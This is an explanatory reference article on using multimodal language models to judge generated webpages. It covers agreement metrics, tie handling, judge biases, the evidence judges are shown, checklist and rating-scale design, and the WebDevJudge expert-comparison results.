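# Multimodal language models as judges of generated webpages, and what human checks do about their biases

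## What a webpage judge does and how its accuracy is measured

A webpage judge is a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, that scores or compares webpages written by other language models. Researchers use judges to rank models and to provide the reward signal when training models to write better pages. Many judges are multimodal, meaning they take images or video as well as text, so they can work from screenshots of a page as well as its code.

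A typical case starts with a short request, such as "build a book review page", an example from *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a test set for judges of web development. Suppose two models each write one. Page A has an attractive grid of book covers, but its star ratings do not respond to clicks. Page B looks plain, but a visitor can type a review and see it appear. *WebDevJudge* records each such case as a request, two pages and a human verdict that A wins, B wins or the two tie. The judge has to predict the verdict from the request and the pages.

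### Why software tests, image comparison and human review fall short

Programmers usually check code with automated tests, such as a script that presses a button and confirms that the right function ran. These tests can confirm that a form validates its input but cannot assess layout or aesthetic quality, as Lei, Che and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebCompass*, a set of web programming tasks for comparing models. Basic checks can also miss many functional faults. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes games whose code compiles into a running program without errors, but which then freeze between scenes or show animations that do not match the player's movements.

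Another option is to compare a screenshot of the page with a picture of the intended result, but a request for "a book review page" comes with no such picture. Even when there is one, common measures of image similarity track quality poorly. *UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) had models rebuild webpages from screenshots and measured the likeness with CLIP, a model that compares the overall content of two images. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored almost ten points higher than the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B on the position of page elements (86.4 against 76.8), but less than four points higher on CLIP (81.6 against 77.8). Measures that work closer to the pixels can do worse. *IGenBench* (2026), which covers infographics rather than webpages, found a correlation of only 0.05 between one of them, SSIM, and its own score for correctness. A screenshot also doesn't show what happens after a click.

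People notice all of these things, but they have limited time. *ArtifactsBench* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2025) gave 1,825 tasks to more than 30 models, which comes to over 54,000 webpages, games and other small programs, but its human study covered only 280 instances. WebDev Arena, a website where visitors compare two pages from unnamed models and vote for one, collects far more opinions, but each vote still needs a person willing to try both pages.

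### Scores, comparisons and checklists

In single-answer grading, the judge scores one page at a time. In pairwise comparison, it receives two pages made for the same request and picks the better one or calls a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of each format. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing every pair among 30 models takes 435 comparisons per request, while single-answer grading takes 30 scores. Single scores may miss small differences between two pages, and they are likely to shift more when someone replaces the judge with another model. Researchers can turn scores into comparisons by counting the higher-scoring page as the winner, which lets them test both formats against the same human verdicts.

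Either format can use a rating scale, on which the judge scores a named quality, for example from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues used four broad qualities (functionality, interface quality, code quality and interactivity) and had the judge rate several narrower criteria under each. A checklist is a list of yes-or-no requirements for one request, and its pass rate becomes the score. For the book review page, a checklist might include "each review shows the book's title" and "a visitor can add a review". Researchers often call a checklist a rubric, and they use the terms loosely. The "checklist" in *ArtifactsBench* consists of ten qualities marked on 10-point scales, which is closer to a rating scale. The wording of the prompt and the evidence the judge receives (code, screenshots or a live browser) also matter.

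### Agreement rate, kappa and ties

The simplest measure of a judge is its agreement rate, the share of cases in which it reaches the same verdict as a human. The verdicts in this table are invented.

| Request | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book review page | A | A | A |
| Recipe site | A | A | A |
| Chess clock | B | B | B |
| Artist's portfolio | B | B | A |
| Weather dashboard | A | A | A |
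| Geography quiz | Tie | B | B |
| To-do list | B | B | B |
| Bakery home page | Tie | Tie | A |
| Loan calculator | A | Tie | A |
| Photo gallery | B | B | B |

The judge matches Expert 1 on seven requests out of ten, so the agreement rate is 70%. Luck alone would produce some of that. Expert 1 chose A four times, B four times and a tie twice, while the judge chose A six times, B four times and never a tie. If both had dealt out their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would have agreed 40% of the time: 0.4 × 0.6 for A, plus 0.4 × 0.4 for B, plus nothing for ties. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the judge covers:

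kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Because kappa corrects for chance, it can be much lower than the raw agreement rate. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), which used a judge on outputs in several media, reports 0.41 on Scott's pi, a similar measure. The judge and the human annotators each marked between 50% and 60% of the outputs as correct, so chance agreement was near 50%, and a pi of 0.41 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 70%.

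Agreement rates also depend on whether ties are counted. Without the two requests that Expert 1 called a tie, the invented judge matches seven verdicts out of eight, so its agreement rate rises from 70% to 87.5% although the judge is no better. In a real test, Li and colleagues had two experts judge 100 pairs of pages from scratch, and the experts agreed on 65.0% of them with ties included and 91.3% without. Most of their disagreements were therefore about whether to call a tie.

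Dropping ties can also hide differences between judges. Zheng and colleagues compared three judges' verdicts with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Without ties, GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 agreed with the voters 87%, 84% and 83% of the time. With ties, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed after the swap counted as a tie. Dropping ties therefore removed the cases in which a judge was inconsistent, and GPT-4 had fewer of them.

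An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how ties were handled. Chi and colleagues removed all ties and report up to 69.1% agreement with website users for an off-the-shelf judge. Li and colleagues kept 109 ties among 654 pairs, and their best judge reached 70.3% agreement with experts. These results are much less similar than they look, because random guessing would score 50% on the tie-free set and about 33% on the other.

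### Ranking models and scoring single pages

People who build benchmarks often care more about how the models rank than about any single page. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 if they are exactly reversed to 1 if they are identical. If people rank four models W, X, Y, Z and the judge ranks them W, Y, X, Z, Spearman's correlation, the most common version, is 0.8. Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves and is high when the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones.

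A judge can rank models correctly and still misjudge individual pages, because averaging a model's scores reduces the effect of each mistake. In a check on 80 difficult webpages, the judge that Yang and colleagues used ranked the models in the same order as people did (a Spearman correlation of 1.0), but its scores for individual pages had a Pearson correlation of only 0.65 with human ratings. That judge would be much more useful for choosing a model to buy than for deciding whether a particular page is ready to publish.

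### Human agreement as the yardstick

If the judge would replace a second expert, its agreement rate of 70% is more fairly compared with how often two experts agree than with 100%. In the invented table, the two experts agree on eight requests out of ten, with a kappa of 0.69, so the judge falls ten points short of a second expert. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a study of suggestions for improving user interfaces, makes the same comparison with real data. GPT-5.4 as judge reached a kappa of 0.48 with the majority of human annotators, about two thirds of the 0.724 that the experts averaged with one another. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.591.

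Comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other also accounts for how hard the cases are. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% when two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far stronger. A test set full of lopsided pairs will make any judge look more accurate, but it should also raise agreement between people.

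A judge whose verdicts are close to the majority view can agree with a random person more often than two random people agree with each other, so human agreement is not a strict ceiling. Human agreement also varies with how people make their judgments. In the study by Li and colleagues, experts agreed on 65.0% of pairs, ties included, when they worked without a checklist, and on 92.0% when they had one for each request. The same judge can therefore look nearly human or well below human, depending on which figure it is compared with.

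### Random error and bias

Agreement rates count a judge's mistakes but don't show whether they tend in one direction. Four such biases recur in research on judges.

- **Position bias** is a verdict that depends on the order of the candidates. The judge prefers page A when A comes first, and page B when B does.
- **Length bias** is a preference for longer work that is no better, such as an answer padded with repetition or a page with more code than it needs.
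- **Self-preference** means that a judge rates its own model's outputs higher than their quality warrants.
- **Leniency** means that a judge passes or praises work that human raters would fail or mark lower. In the study of interface suggestions, GPT-5.4 at first had a false positive rate of 0.43: it accepted 43% of the items that people had rejected.

Averaging over more pages reduces a judge's random error but not its bias. Suppose a judge's scores on a 5-point scale typically miss the human score by one point, as often above as below. The error in the average is about 0.1 points over 100 pages and about 0.01 over 10,000, because it falls with the square root of the number of pages. A judge that adds half a point to every page is still half a point too high after 10,000 pages. If every model gets the same extra half point, their ranking doesn't change and only the absolute scores are wrong.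 If only long pages, or pages by the judge's own model, get the bonus, the ranking may be wrong too, and a larger sample makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

Position bias is the easiest of the four to handle because the experimenter controls the order. Zheng and colleagues suggest either running each comparison twice with the pages swapped and counting a win only when both runs agree, or choosing the order at random, which turns the bias into random error. Changing the order doesn't remove biases related to length or authorship, because those are properties of the page itself.

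A judge's scores can correlate highly with experts' scores and still be biased, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. *MC-Search* (2026), which concerns answers to search questions, not webpages, compared a judge's scores with those of experts on 100 answers. The scores for "alignment" had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 and an average gap between judge and experts of 0.275. The scores for "coherence" had a correlation of only 0.61, but an average gap of 0.02. The alignment scores were therefore more biased despite their higher correlation. Estimating and subtracting such a gap requires a sample of human labels.

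### Origins in the judging of chatbots

Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of the method in 2023, using chatbot answers. Their MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. On the opening questions, GPT-4 agreed with these people 66% of the time with ties included, while the people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Without ties, the figures were 85% and 81%. The paper also documented several of the flaws above. When GPT-4 compared two very similar answers, it gave the same verdict after their order was swapped in only 65% of cases. When a list was padded with reworded repeats of its own items, GPT-3.5 and Claude wrongly preferred the padded answer in 91% of trials and GPT-4 in 9%, though the test used only 23 answers. The study had too little data to determine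 whether judges favour their own work.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the question to multimodal models. The models judged answers to questions about photographs, charts and other images, not generated webpages, and six of the authors provided the human judgments. The study tested scoring, pairwise comparison and batch ranking, three tasks that *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) still uses. The best judge, GPT-4V, matched the human choice in 63.6% of pairs with ties included and 77.3% without ties. Its scores on a 1-to-5 scale correlated with human scores at only 0.490. The correlation for Google's Gemini was 0.304, largely because it gave most answers about a 4 and seldom a 1 or a 2.

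Those figures alone do not prove that scoring was the weaker skill, because a percentage of matching verdicts cannot be compared directly with a correlation. Chen and colleagues also measured both skills the same way, by asking annotators whether they accepted each of the model's judgments. The annotators accepted 79.3% of GPT-4V's pairwise verdicts and 69.9% of its scores. This work led to the view that multimodal judges are close to people at comparing but poor at scoring. That view is based on models now several generations old and on material other than webpages, and later sections examine whether it still holds.

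## What the judge is shown and how it is asked to score

Most judges work from a record of a webpage, not the live page. A program runs the page's code in a browser, records part of what happens, and puts the record into a prompt with the request for the page and the scoring instructions. The judge replies in text, and another program extracts and combines the scores. Each step can change the verdict, so two teams using the same model as judge can reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of pages.

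### Running the page

The browser runs inside a sandbox, an isolated environment in which faulty code can do no harm. It is usually a copy of Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, running "headless", which means it draws pages without showing them on a monitor. *ArtifactsBench* uses a window of 1024 by 768 pixels, while *WebVR* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a test in which models rebuild a webpage from a screen recording, uses one of 2560 by 1440. Many pages rearrange themselves to fit the window, so the two judges could see different layouts of the same page. *ArtifactsBench* also displays only the last block of HTML or SVG code in a model's answer, so if a model spreads its page over several blocks, the judge might not be shown all of it.

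Li and colleagues removed cases from their WebDevJudge test set if a page didn't run or needed unusual software, which cut 2,460 cases to 1,713 before they drew their sample. Their results therefore come from judges that were rarely shown a blank page. A developer who scores everything a model produces also needs rules for scoring pages that don't run.

When the model that builds the page can also inspect it in a browser, the evaluator needs separate evidence. *RefCraft* (2026), a test of agents that build webpages from visual references, captures its own views of the finished page and does not use the views the builder saw while working.

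### Four kinds of evidence

The four designs in this table differ mainly in how much of the page's behaviour they show the judge. The last column uses the earlier example of Page A, the attractive book review page whose star ratings don't respond to clicks.

| Design | Evidence | How the judge could notice the faulty stars |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Code and one screenshot of the page as it loads | By reading the code |
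| *ArtifactsBench* | Code and three screenshots: before, during and after a scripted interaction | From the screenshots if the script clicks a star, otherwise from the code |
| Dai and colleagues | Code and a video of scrolling and hovering | By reading the code, because the script does not click |
| Lei and colleagues | The live page, operated through browser tools, and its code | By clicking a star |

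A judge given a page's code and one screenshot can see the layout, colours and text at the top of the page, but has to infer everything else from the code. Li and colleagues measured how reliable this is with 502 small tasks, such as clicking a tab and checking that the right view appears. People had tried each task on a live page and found that 279 worked and 223 did not. GPT-4.1, reading only the code, wrongly failed only 10% of the working features, but the published figures imply that it passed about 43% of the broken ones.

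The agent UI-TARS-1.5, which operates a page with simulated mouse and keyboard actions, made the opposite mistake. It passed only about 19% of the broken features but rejected 30% of the working ones, often because it failed to find or use them. Both judges were right on 75.1% of tasks overall. Li and colleagues then combined the two, passing an interactive feature if either judge passed it. This rule can pass working features that the agent missed, but it cannot remove a false pass by the code reader. It raised agreement with experts by only a little over one percentage point.

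The single screenshot added little in this design. Removing it lowered GPT-4.1's agreement with experts on paired pages from 70.3% to 69.6%, while removing the code lowered it to 60.6%. Visual evidence may still matter, because the screenshot shows only the opening screen, a small part of what a visitor sees.

**Code with three screenshots.** *ArtifactsBench* sends the judge three screenshots along with the evaluated model's full answer, which may include that model's own description of the features it built. The sequence of screenshots can show that a menu opened or a game piece moved. The paper acknowledges that three screenshots cannot fully capture a long series of steps or the physics of a game. They also cannot show what a button does if the script never presses it.

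Dai and colleagues give their judge, Kimi-K2.5, a page's HTML code and a video of the page. A fixed script scrolls through the page and hovers over its elements, so the video shows motion, such as images that fade in as the page scrolls. Where the code and the video conflict, the video takes precedence. For example, if the code sets a heading to red but another rule turns it blue, the judge should treat it as blue. This matters because judges that saw only code sometimes gave high scores to pages that appeared blank.

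Video can still miss short animations. Dai and colleagues sample recordings at two frames per second for models other than GPT and Claude. If the judge reads video at that rate, a 300-millisecond animation can fall between two frames. Judges given only video also had trouble telling strong models apart, but that result is hard to interpret because the published prompt for the video-only condition also lists the source code among the judge's inputs.

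**A live page.** Lei and colleagues give the judge control of the browser when it scores newly generated pages. The judge is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it works in four stages:

1. A model writes a checklist, which then stays fixed, so that the judge can't change the requirements to suit the page.
2. The agent opens the page, then clicks, types and scrolls. It saves screenshots, error messages and snapshots of the page's structure.
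3. The agent writes short test programs. If a test fails because a button has an unexpected name, the agent may change how the test finds the button, but not what the button has to do.
4. The agent scores each item and cites its evidence. The system discards any score that has no screenshot, test result or error log behind it.

Of the four designs, only this one lets the judge choose an action based on what it has just seen. It is also expensive, at an average of $4.66 per task with Claude Opus 4.5. Even with a live browser, the agent is too slow to follow fast games and continuous animation reliably. For tasks that only edit or repair an existing page, Lei and colleagues use a cheaper judge that reads the code changes and compares screenshots from before and after.

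### Writing the prompt

A typical prompt contains the request, the evidence, the scoring criteria and the format for the reply. Designers also have to decide what to leave out. *BoT-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, describes a judge that scores a screenshot without seeing the code, so that its score stays independent of the score from a separate code judge. A single-call version supplies the screenshot and code together and instructs the judge not to look at the code until it has scored the screenshot, but nothing enforces that instruction. A two-turn version supplies the code only after the judge has scored the screenshot, which removes the problem but requires a second call.

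What the judge is shown can also depend on which quality it is scoring. *ProductWebGen* (2026), a test set of product pages, gives the judge HTML code to check whether a page follows each clause of its instructions, but a screenshot to score how the page looks. *RefCraft* makes some checks by measuring the page directly in the browser and sends the rest to a judge that sees neither the HTML nor the name of the model that built the page.

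Screenshots need explanation too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, gives the judge screenshots of the opening view, the full page and, where needed, an "expanded" view with hidden sections opened. The prompt explains each image and lists any browser error messages, with a warning that features relying on the failing code probably don't work.

Many prompts require the judge to give evidence before a score. In *RefCraft*, the judge has to note the requirement, what it observed and the difference between them before rating an item. This makes a bad verdict easier to trace, although a judge can still misread the image and then justify its misreading fluently.

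Other instructions are meant to prevent known faults. Li and colleagues tell the judge to ignore the order of the pages and the length of the code. *The Verification Horizon* tells it to use the full scale and not to default to high scores. Li and colleagues also ask for flexibility about wording, so that a heading counts even if its text differs from the checklist. Judges don't always comply. In one case, the checklist required a row for rating "Demonstration" and the page called it "Presentation". Human evaluators accepted the row, but a language model and an agent rejected it.

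### Rating scales, ten-point items and yes-or-no checks

Li and colleagues use 13 criteria, each rated from 1 to 5. Four cover functionality (core features, content, unusual inputs and error handling) and three cover interface quality (consistency, layout and visual appeal). Another three cover code quality (readability, modularity and efficiency), and the last three cover interactivity (whether controls work well, whether they produce the right result and whether the page is easy to use). Totals range from 13 to 65. A page wins if its total is more than one point higher than the other page's, so 45 against 44 is a tie.

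The same criteria apply to every request, which makes scores easy to compare across tasks. But the criteria are vague, since the scale doesn't define what earns a 3 for "core functionality" on a chess clock or a bakery site. Summing the criteria also weights them implicitly. Code quality, which visitors never see, accounts for three of the 13 criteria and therefore 23% of the total.

*ArtifactsBench* tries to be more specific by scoring each task on its own list of ten items worth 10 points each. A model called Hunyuan-Turbos drafts the items, and people refine them. Half concern what the judge can see and half concern the code. The items are less tailored than "per-task checklist" suggests, because the model is prompted to rewrite the first four for the request and keep the other six close to an example. Those six cover robustness, innovative features, redundant features, engineering quality,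 visual design and smooth interaction.

Some of these standards are too precise for the evidence. The example item on interaction requires the page to respond to a click within 100 milliseconds and its transitions to last 300 to 500 milliseconds. Three still images can't show these timings, so the judge has to estimate them from the code. The item on innovation awards three points for each useful extra feature, up to ten, and the item on redundancy deducts three for each unnecessary one, so the judge has to decide which extras are useful.

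Dai and colleagues break the task into between 32 and 248 yes-or-no checks per page, each covering one visible property. "A red rounded button with white text" becomes four checks: whether there is a button, whether it is red, whether its corners are rounded and whether its text is white. The checks fall into four groups: overall style, navigation and footer, the layout of each section, and interaction and motion. Every check counts equally towards the pass rate.

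Small checks leave less room for interpretation and show exactly where a page lost marks. They work best when someone has specified the page in detail. Dai and colleagues write their checks from a description of the target page, then delete any that the reference page fails. A request for "a book review page" comes with no target page, so whoever writes the checklist has to guess what the page should contain.

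Li and colleagues faced that problem with their own checklists, which they arrange as trees. Each tree has three branches: "intention" for the purpose of the page, "static" for visible elements and "dynamic" for interactive behaviour. The branches divide into smaller parts until each leaf is a single yes-or-no requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the trees because a person needed about 20 minutes to write each one. Some trees were too broad or too specific when the request was general.

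To score one page, the judge marks each leaf as a pass or a fail. The system calculates the pass rate for each branch and combines the three rates with weights of 1 for intention, 3 for static and 2 for dynamic. When the judge sees two pages together, it picks the better page on each leaf or calls a tie, and the system applies the same weights to the share of leaves each page wins. The page with the higher total wins, without the one-point tie threshold used with the rating scale.

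The weights have less effect than they seem to, because an average tree already has 3.6 intention leaves, 15.6 static leaves and 10.6 dynamic leaves, a ratio close to 1 to 4 to 3. Each static or dynamic leaf gets about 3% of the total, and each intention leaf gets nearly 5%.

### Turning the reply into numbers

Judges usually reply in JSON, a text format that pairs labels with values, so that a program can read the scores, but this step can fail. *SaaSBench* (2026), a test of agents that build business software, caps scores at the allowed maximum. When a judge's reply is unreadable, it leaves the item out of both the points earned and the points available. If a page earns 5 of 6 points on one item and the reply on a second six-point item is unreadable, the page scores 83%. It would score 42% if the missing item counted as zero. Neither figure is right, because counting zero penalizes the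 page for the judge's error, while leaving the item out can raise the score of a page that would have failed it.

In the design by Lei and colleagues, the scoring depends on how a page fails. A page that doesn't start gets zero for function and appearance. If a page crashes during use, every feature the agent could no longer test gets zero. If part of a page never appears, the score for function covers only the features the agent could reach. A page with a missing section gets a lower score for running properly, but it may keep a higher score for function than a page that shows the section and then crashes.

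### One page scored in two ways

The following prompt, written for this reference, asks a judge to score Page A:

> You are reviewing a webpage made for the request "build a book review page". You have its source code and a screenshot taken when it loaded. Where they conflict, trust the screenshot. For each item below, note your evidence in one sentence before giving a verdict. If you find no evidence that a feature works, treat it as not working. Reply only with a JSON object.

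For the rating scale, the prompt continues with the 13 criteria and the line "Rate each from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent)." Suppose the judge gives these invented scores to Page A and then scores Page B, the plain page where visitors can post a review.

| Quality | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality (4 criteria) | 2 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10 | 5 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 15 |
| Interface (3 criteria) | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 |
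| Code (3 criteria) | 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 |
| Interactivity (3 criteria) | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| **Total** | **43** | **45** |

Page A scores 43 out of 65 and Page B scores 45. A two-point lead is just enough to win, so if the judge had given Page B one point less on any criterion, the result would have been a tie.

For the checklist, the prompt ends with 12 requirements and the line "Mark each as pass or fail."

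| Branch | Requirement | Page A | Page B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The page presents book reviews | Pass | Pass |
| Intention | Visitors can contribute reviews | Fail | Pass |
| Static | Book covers | Pass | Fail |
| Static | Book titles | Pass | Pass |
| Static | Authors' names | Pass | Fail |
| Static | Star icons | Pass | Fail |
| Static | Text of existing reviews | Pass | Pass |
| Static | Form for a new review | Pass | Pass |
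| Dynamic | Clicking a star records a rating | Fail | Fail |
| Dynamic | Visitors can type in the form | Pass | Pass |
| Dynamic | Submitting the form adds the review | Fail | Pass |
| Dynamic | A menu sorts the books | Pass | Pass |

Page A passes one of two intention checks, all six static checks and two of four dynamic checks. With weights of 1, 3 and 2, the scores are:

Page A = (1 × 0.50 + 3 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.50) / 6 = 75%

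Page B = (1 × 1.00 + 3 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.75) / 6 = 67%

The rating scale favours Page B because seven of its 13 criteria cover functionality and interactivity. Page A wins under the checklist, which gives half its weight to visible elements, although neither page has changed.

The verdict also depends on whether the judge reads the evidence correctly. Suppose the code for Page A's stars looks sound but fails when it runs. A judge that wrongly passes the check on clicking a star would raise Page A's score from 75% to 83%.

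### How weights reverse a ranking

Giving the three branches equal weight is enough to reverse the checklist result:

Page A = (0.50 + 1.00 + 0.50) / 3 = 67%

Page B = (1.00 + 0.50 + 0.75) / 3 = 75%

For these two pages, Page A wins only if the static weight is greater than the intention weight plus half the dynamic weight. Whether it should be that large is a judgment about what matters in a book review page. Li and colleagues told their human experts to put working functions ahead of appearance in most cases, yet their checklist gives static elements more weight than dynamic ones. The instructions and the checklist don't directly conflict, because a static check can cover something useful, such as the presence of a form. Still, a page can earn most of the static marks even if few of its functions work.

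Splitting a requirement into several checks can also give it more weight. Page A passes nine of 12 checks and Page B passes eight, so Page A wins if every check counts equally. But if someone replaces "submitting the form adds the review" with three checks, for the reviewer's name, the text and the date, Page B passes all three and Page A fails them, so Page B wins by ten to nine.

The number of checks in each group also affects real rankings. In the main results of Dai and colleagues, Kimi-K2.5 leads GPT-5.2-Thinking by 79.1 to 77.9. If the four groups of checks counted equally, the published group scores would average 79.00 for Kimi-K2.5 and 79.02 for GPT-5.2-Thinking.

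One alternative is to give each check an explicit weight. *PrismaCoder* (2026), a paper on training open models to write code from images, has a model write yes-or-no questions and weight them 0.8 to 1.0 for critical requirements, 0.4 to 0.7 for important ones and 0.1 to 0.3 for minor ones. A page would then lose more points for a missing review form than for a missing author's name. The weights can be inspected, though they still reflect a model's judgment of what matters.

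Even with the weights fixed, the type of average can change the result. Lei and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which penalises uneven performance. They divide each item's score by its maximum to get a rate *r*, then calculate:

score = number of items / sum of (1 / *r*)

An item that scores zero counts as one point, because the formula can't divide by zero. Suppose a page earns 10, 10 and 0 on three ten-point items. Its ordinary average is 67%, but its harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + 10), or 25%. The lower score suits a shopping site where only the payment button fails, but it is harsh on a page whose only fault is a missing decoration.

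The formula also cancels most of the weights in the checklist. Lei and colleagues assign 60 to 70 of the 100 points to implementing the request, about three times as many as the 20 to 25 they assign to design. But the formula divides each item's score by that item's maximum, which removes this difference, and the overall result then averages the implementation and design scores with equal weight.

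The choice of average appears to have affected whether GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro ranked higher at editing webpages. GPT-5.2 scored higher on 13 of 16 types of edit when Lei and colleagues averaged the results for each type, but Gemini scored higher in the main results, which score each task as a whole. They attribute the reversal to the harmonic mean, because GPT-5.2 was less consistent and its worst results pulled its score down sharply.

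## Comparison with expert preferences

WebDevJudge, a benchmark that Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, contains 654 pairs of webpages. People opened and used both pages in each pair before giving a verdict, so the benchmark measures how well an automated judge could replace a careful human reviewer.

### How experts relabelled the pairs

The pairs come from WebDev Arena, where visitors try both apps before they vote, according to Arena. Li and colleagues started with 10,501 of these comparisons and removed duplicate, unsafe and unclear requests before testing whether the pages ran. Duplicates were common because many visitors picked a sample request from the home screen. *WebDev Arena*, a report by the site's operators, LMArena, counts 4,189 requests for a clone of the code editor VS Code among 103,096 votes. About a third of the final pairs concern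 digital design and another third games and apps. The rest include simulations and clones of well-known sites.

Every comparison had a visitor's vote, but Li and colleagues did not trust the votes enough to use them as labels. Each vote records one person's unchecked taste, and the option to call both pages bad can hide a real difference between two flawed pages. The two experts who judged 100 pairs without a checklist agreed with each other on 65.0% of them but matched the visitors' votes on only 53.0%. With ties excluded, they agreed with each other on 91.3% and with the votes on 77.4%.

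Even with ties excluded, the experts preferred the page the visitor had not chosen more than one time in five, so ties don't fully explain the disagreement. This doesn't prove the visitors wrong, because a visitor who asks for a bakery home page knows what they had in mind, while an expert has to guess. The experts were two of the paper's own authors, with backgrounds in computer science and software engineering, and they may value different things in a page than the visitors do.

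The experts' 92.0% agreement when using checklists comes from a trial on 50 pairs, for which Li and colleagues wrote the checklists by hand. A third person labelled the same pairs using checklists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and agreement was 90.0%. Since the model's checklists seemed to work nearly as well, the experts used them for the remaining pairs. Their final agreement was 89.7% with ties and 94.0% without.

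### Whether checklists make the labels more valid

Most of the increase from 65.0% to 92.0% comes from better agreement about ties. When ties are left out, agreement rises only from 91.3% to 95.5%. The checklists may also not account for the whole increase, because they came with written guidelines. Under these, experts had to name a winner whenever they saw an important difference, which alone would settle many ties. They also had to let the checklist decide difficult cases. Following the same rules would make experts agree more often even if the rules were bad.

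Still, the new labels are arguably better, because a checklist makes reviewers try features they might otherwise skip. In the book review example, someone glancing at the two pages could easily choose Page A for its attractive covers, but a reviewer who has to check that "submitting the form adds the review" will discover that Page A fails. *The Verification Horizon* reports that checklists made its human raters less inclined to prefer pages that looked impressive but did not work.

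For the new labels, made with checklists, Li and colleagues report only how well the annotators agreed with one another, so the labels could be closer to what visitors wanted or further from it. Showing that they are more valid would require an outside measure, such as whether visitors can complete a task on the winning page.

A separate problem is that Gemini wrote the checklists of what a page should contain, which shaped the experts' verdicts. In some experiments, the judges used the same checklists. If a checklist omits something important, the expert and the judge may both overlook it, and their agreement will make the judge look more accurate than it is.

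In pairwise comparison, this effect was probably small, because judges agreed with the experts about equally often with and without the checklists. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did not benefit noticeably from having written the checklists. Using the rating scale, it matched the experts on 76.7% of the pairs with a clear winner, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4.1. In single-answer grading, however, checklists raised agreement by about ten points, and some of that gain could come from the judges and experts using the same checklist.

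### How close the judges came

In pairwise comparison, GPT-4.1 matched the experts more often than any other model, on 70.3% of all pairs, compared with 84.6% for people. Claude 4 Sonnet's 70.2% is effectively the same, because the margin of error on 654 pairs is about 3.5 points either way. The 14-point gap between these two models and people is too large to be chance.

Ties account for much of that gap. GPT-4.1's 70.3% corresponds to 460 correct verdicts out of 654, and its 83.5% on the 545 pairs where the experts chose a winner corresponds to 455. If both figures come from the same run, GPT-4.1 judged only about five of the experts' 109 ties correctly, and more than half of its mistakes were on tied pairs. A judge that never calls a tie can't score above 83.3% on this test, even if it picks the better page in every other pair.

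The rating scale's narrow one-point margin for ties contributes to this. A wider margin would identify more ties but also turn some correct wins into ties. But the margin can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 scored a similar 68.7% when asked directly to choose A, B or a tie.

The number of ties also affects comparisons between versions of the paper. GPT-4.1 scores 70.3% on the conference version, which has 109 ties, and 66.1% on a preprint version, which has 138. The score difference amounts to 28 pairs, nearly as many as the 29 extra ties in the preprint. A "best judge" result from this test should therefore be reported with the version of the labels used.

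### Comparing pages and scoring them separately

Li and colleagues found that pairwise comparison beat single-answer grading by about eight points on average. The table shows the percentage of verdicts from eight of the judges that matched the experts' on the 545 pairs with a clear winner.

| Judge | Rating scale, single page | Rating scale, pair | Checklist, single page | Checklist, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
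| GPT-4.1 | 69.7 | 83.5 | 74.5 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4o | 63.9 | 80.4 | 74.9 | 80.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 65.1 | 79.8 | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.2 | 78.3 | 73.2 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.4 | 76.7 | 73.4 | 73.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.4 | 76.3 | 73.4 | 79.6 |

Across all 17 models that used the rating scale, pairwise comparison outperforms single-answer grading by an average of 14 points on these clear pairs. The gap is smaller when ties count, probably because single-answer grading often gives both pages scores within a point of each other. It therefore produces more ties, some of which match the experts' ties.

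Comparing two pages is easier than scoring them separately, because the judge only has to identify how they differ. To score them separately, it has to apply the same standard each time, so that a 4 for layout means the same for both pages. Different models seem to apply quite different standards. Two models usually gave the same verdict on more than 75% of pairs in pairwise comparison, but their agreement in single-answer grading was typically between 50% and 65%.

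*Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) compared two ways of scoring pages on 200 WebDev Arena pairs in which the visitor had chosen a winner. A judge that scored several qualities had 43.3% higher agreement with the visitors than one that gave a single overall score. Part of the reason is that a single score leaves fewer ways to separate two pages, so it produces more ties, which can never match a vote for one page.

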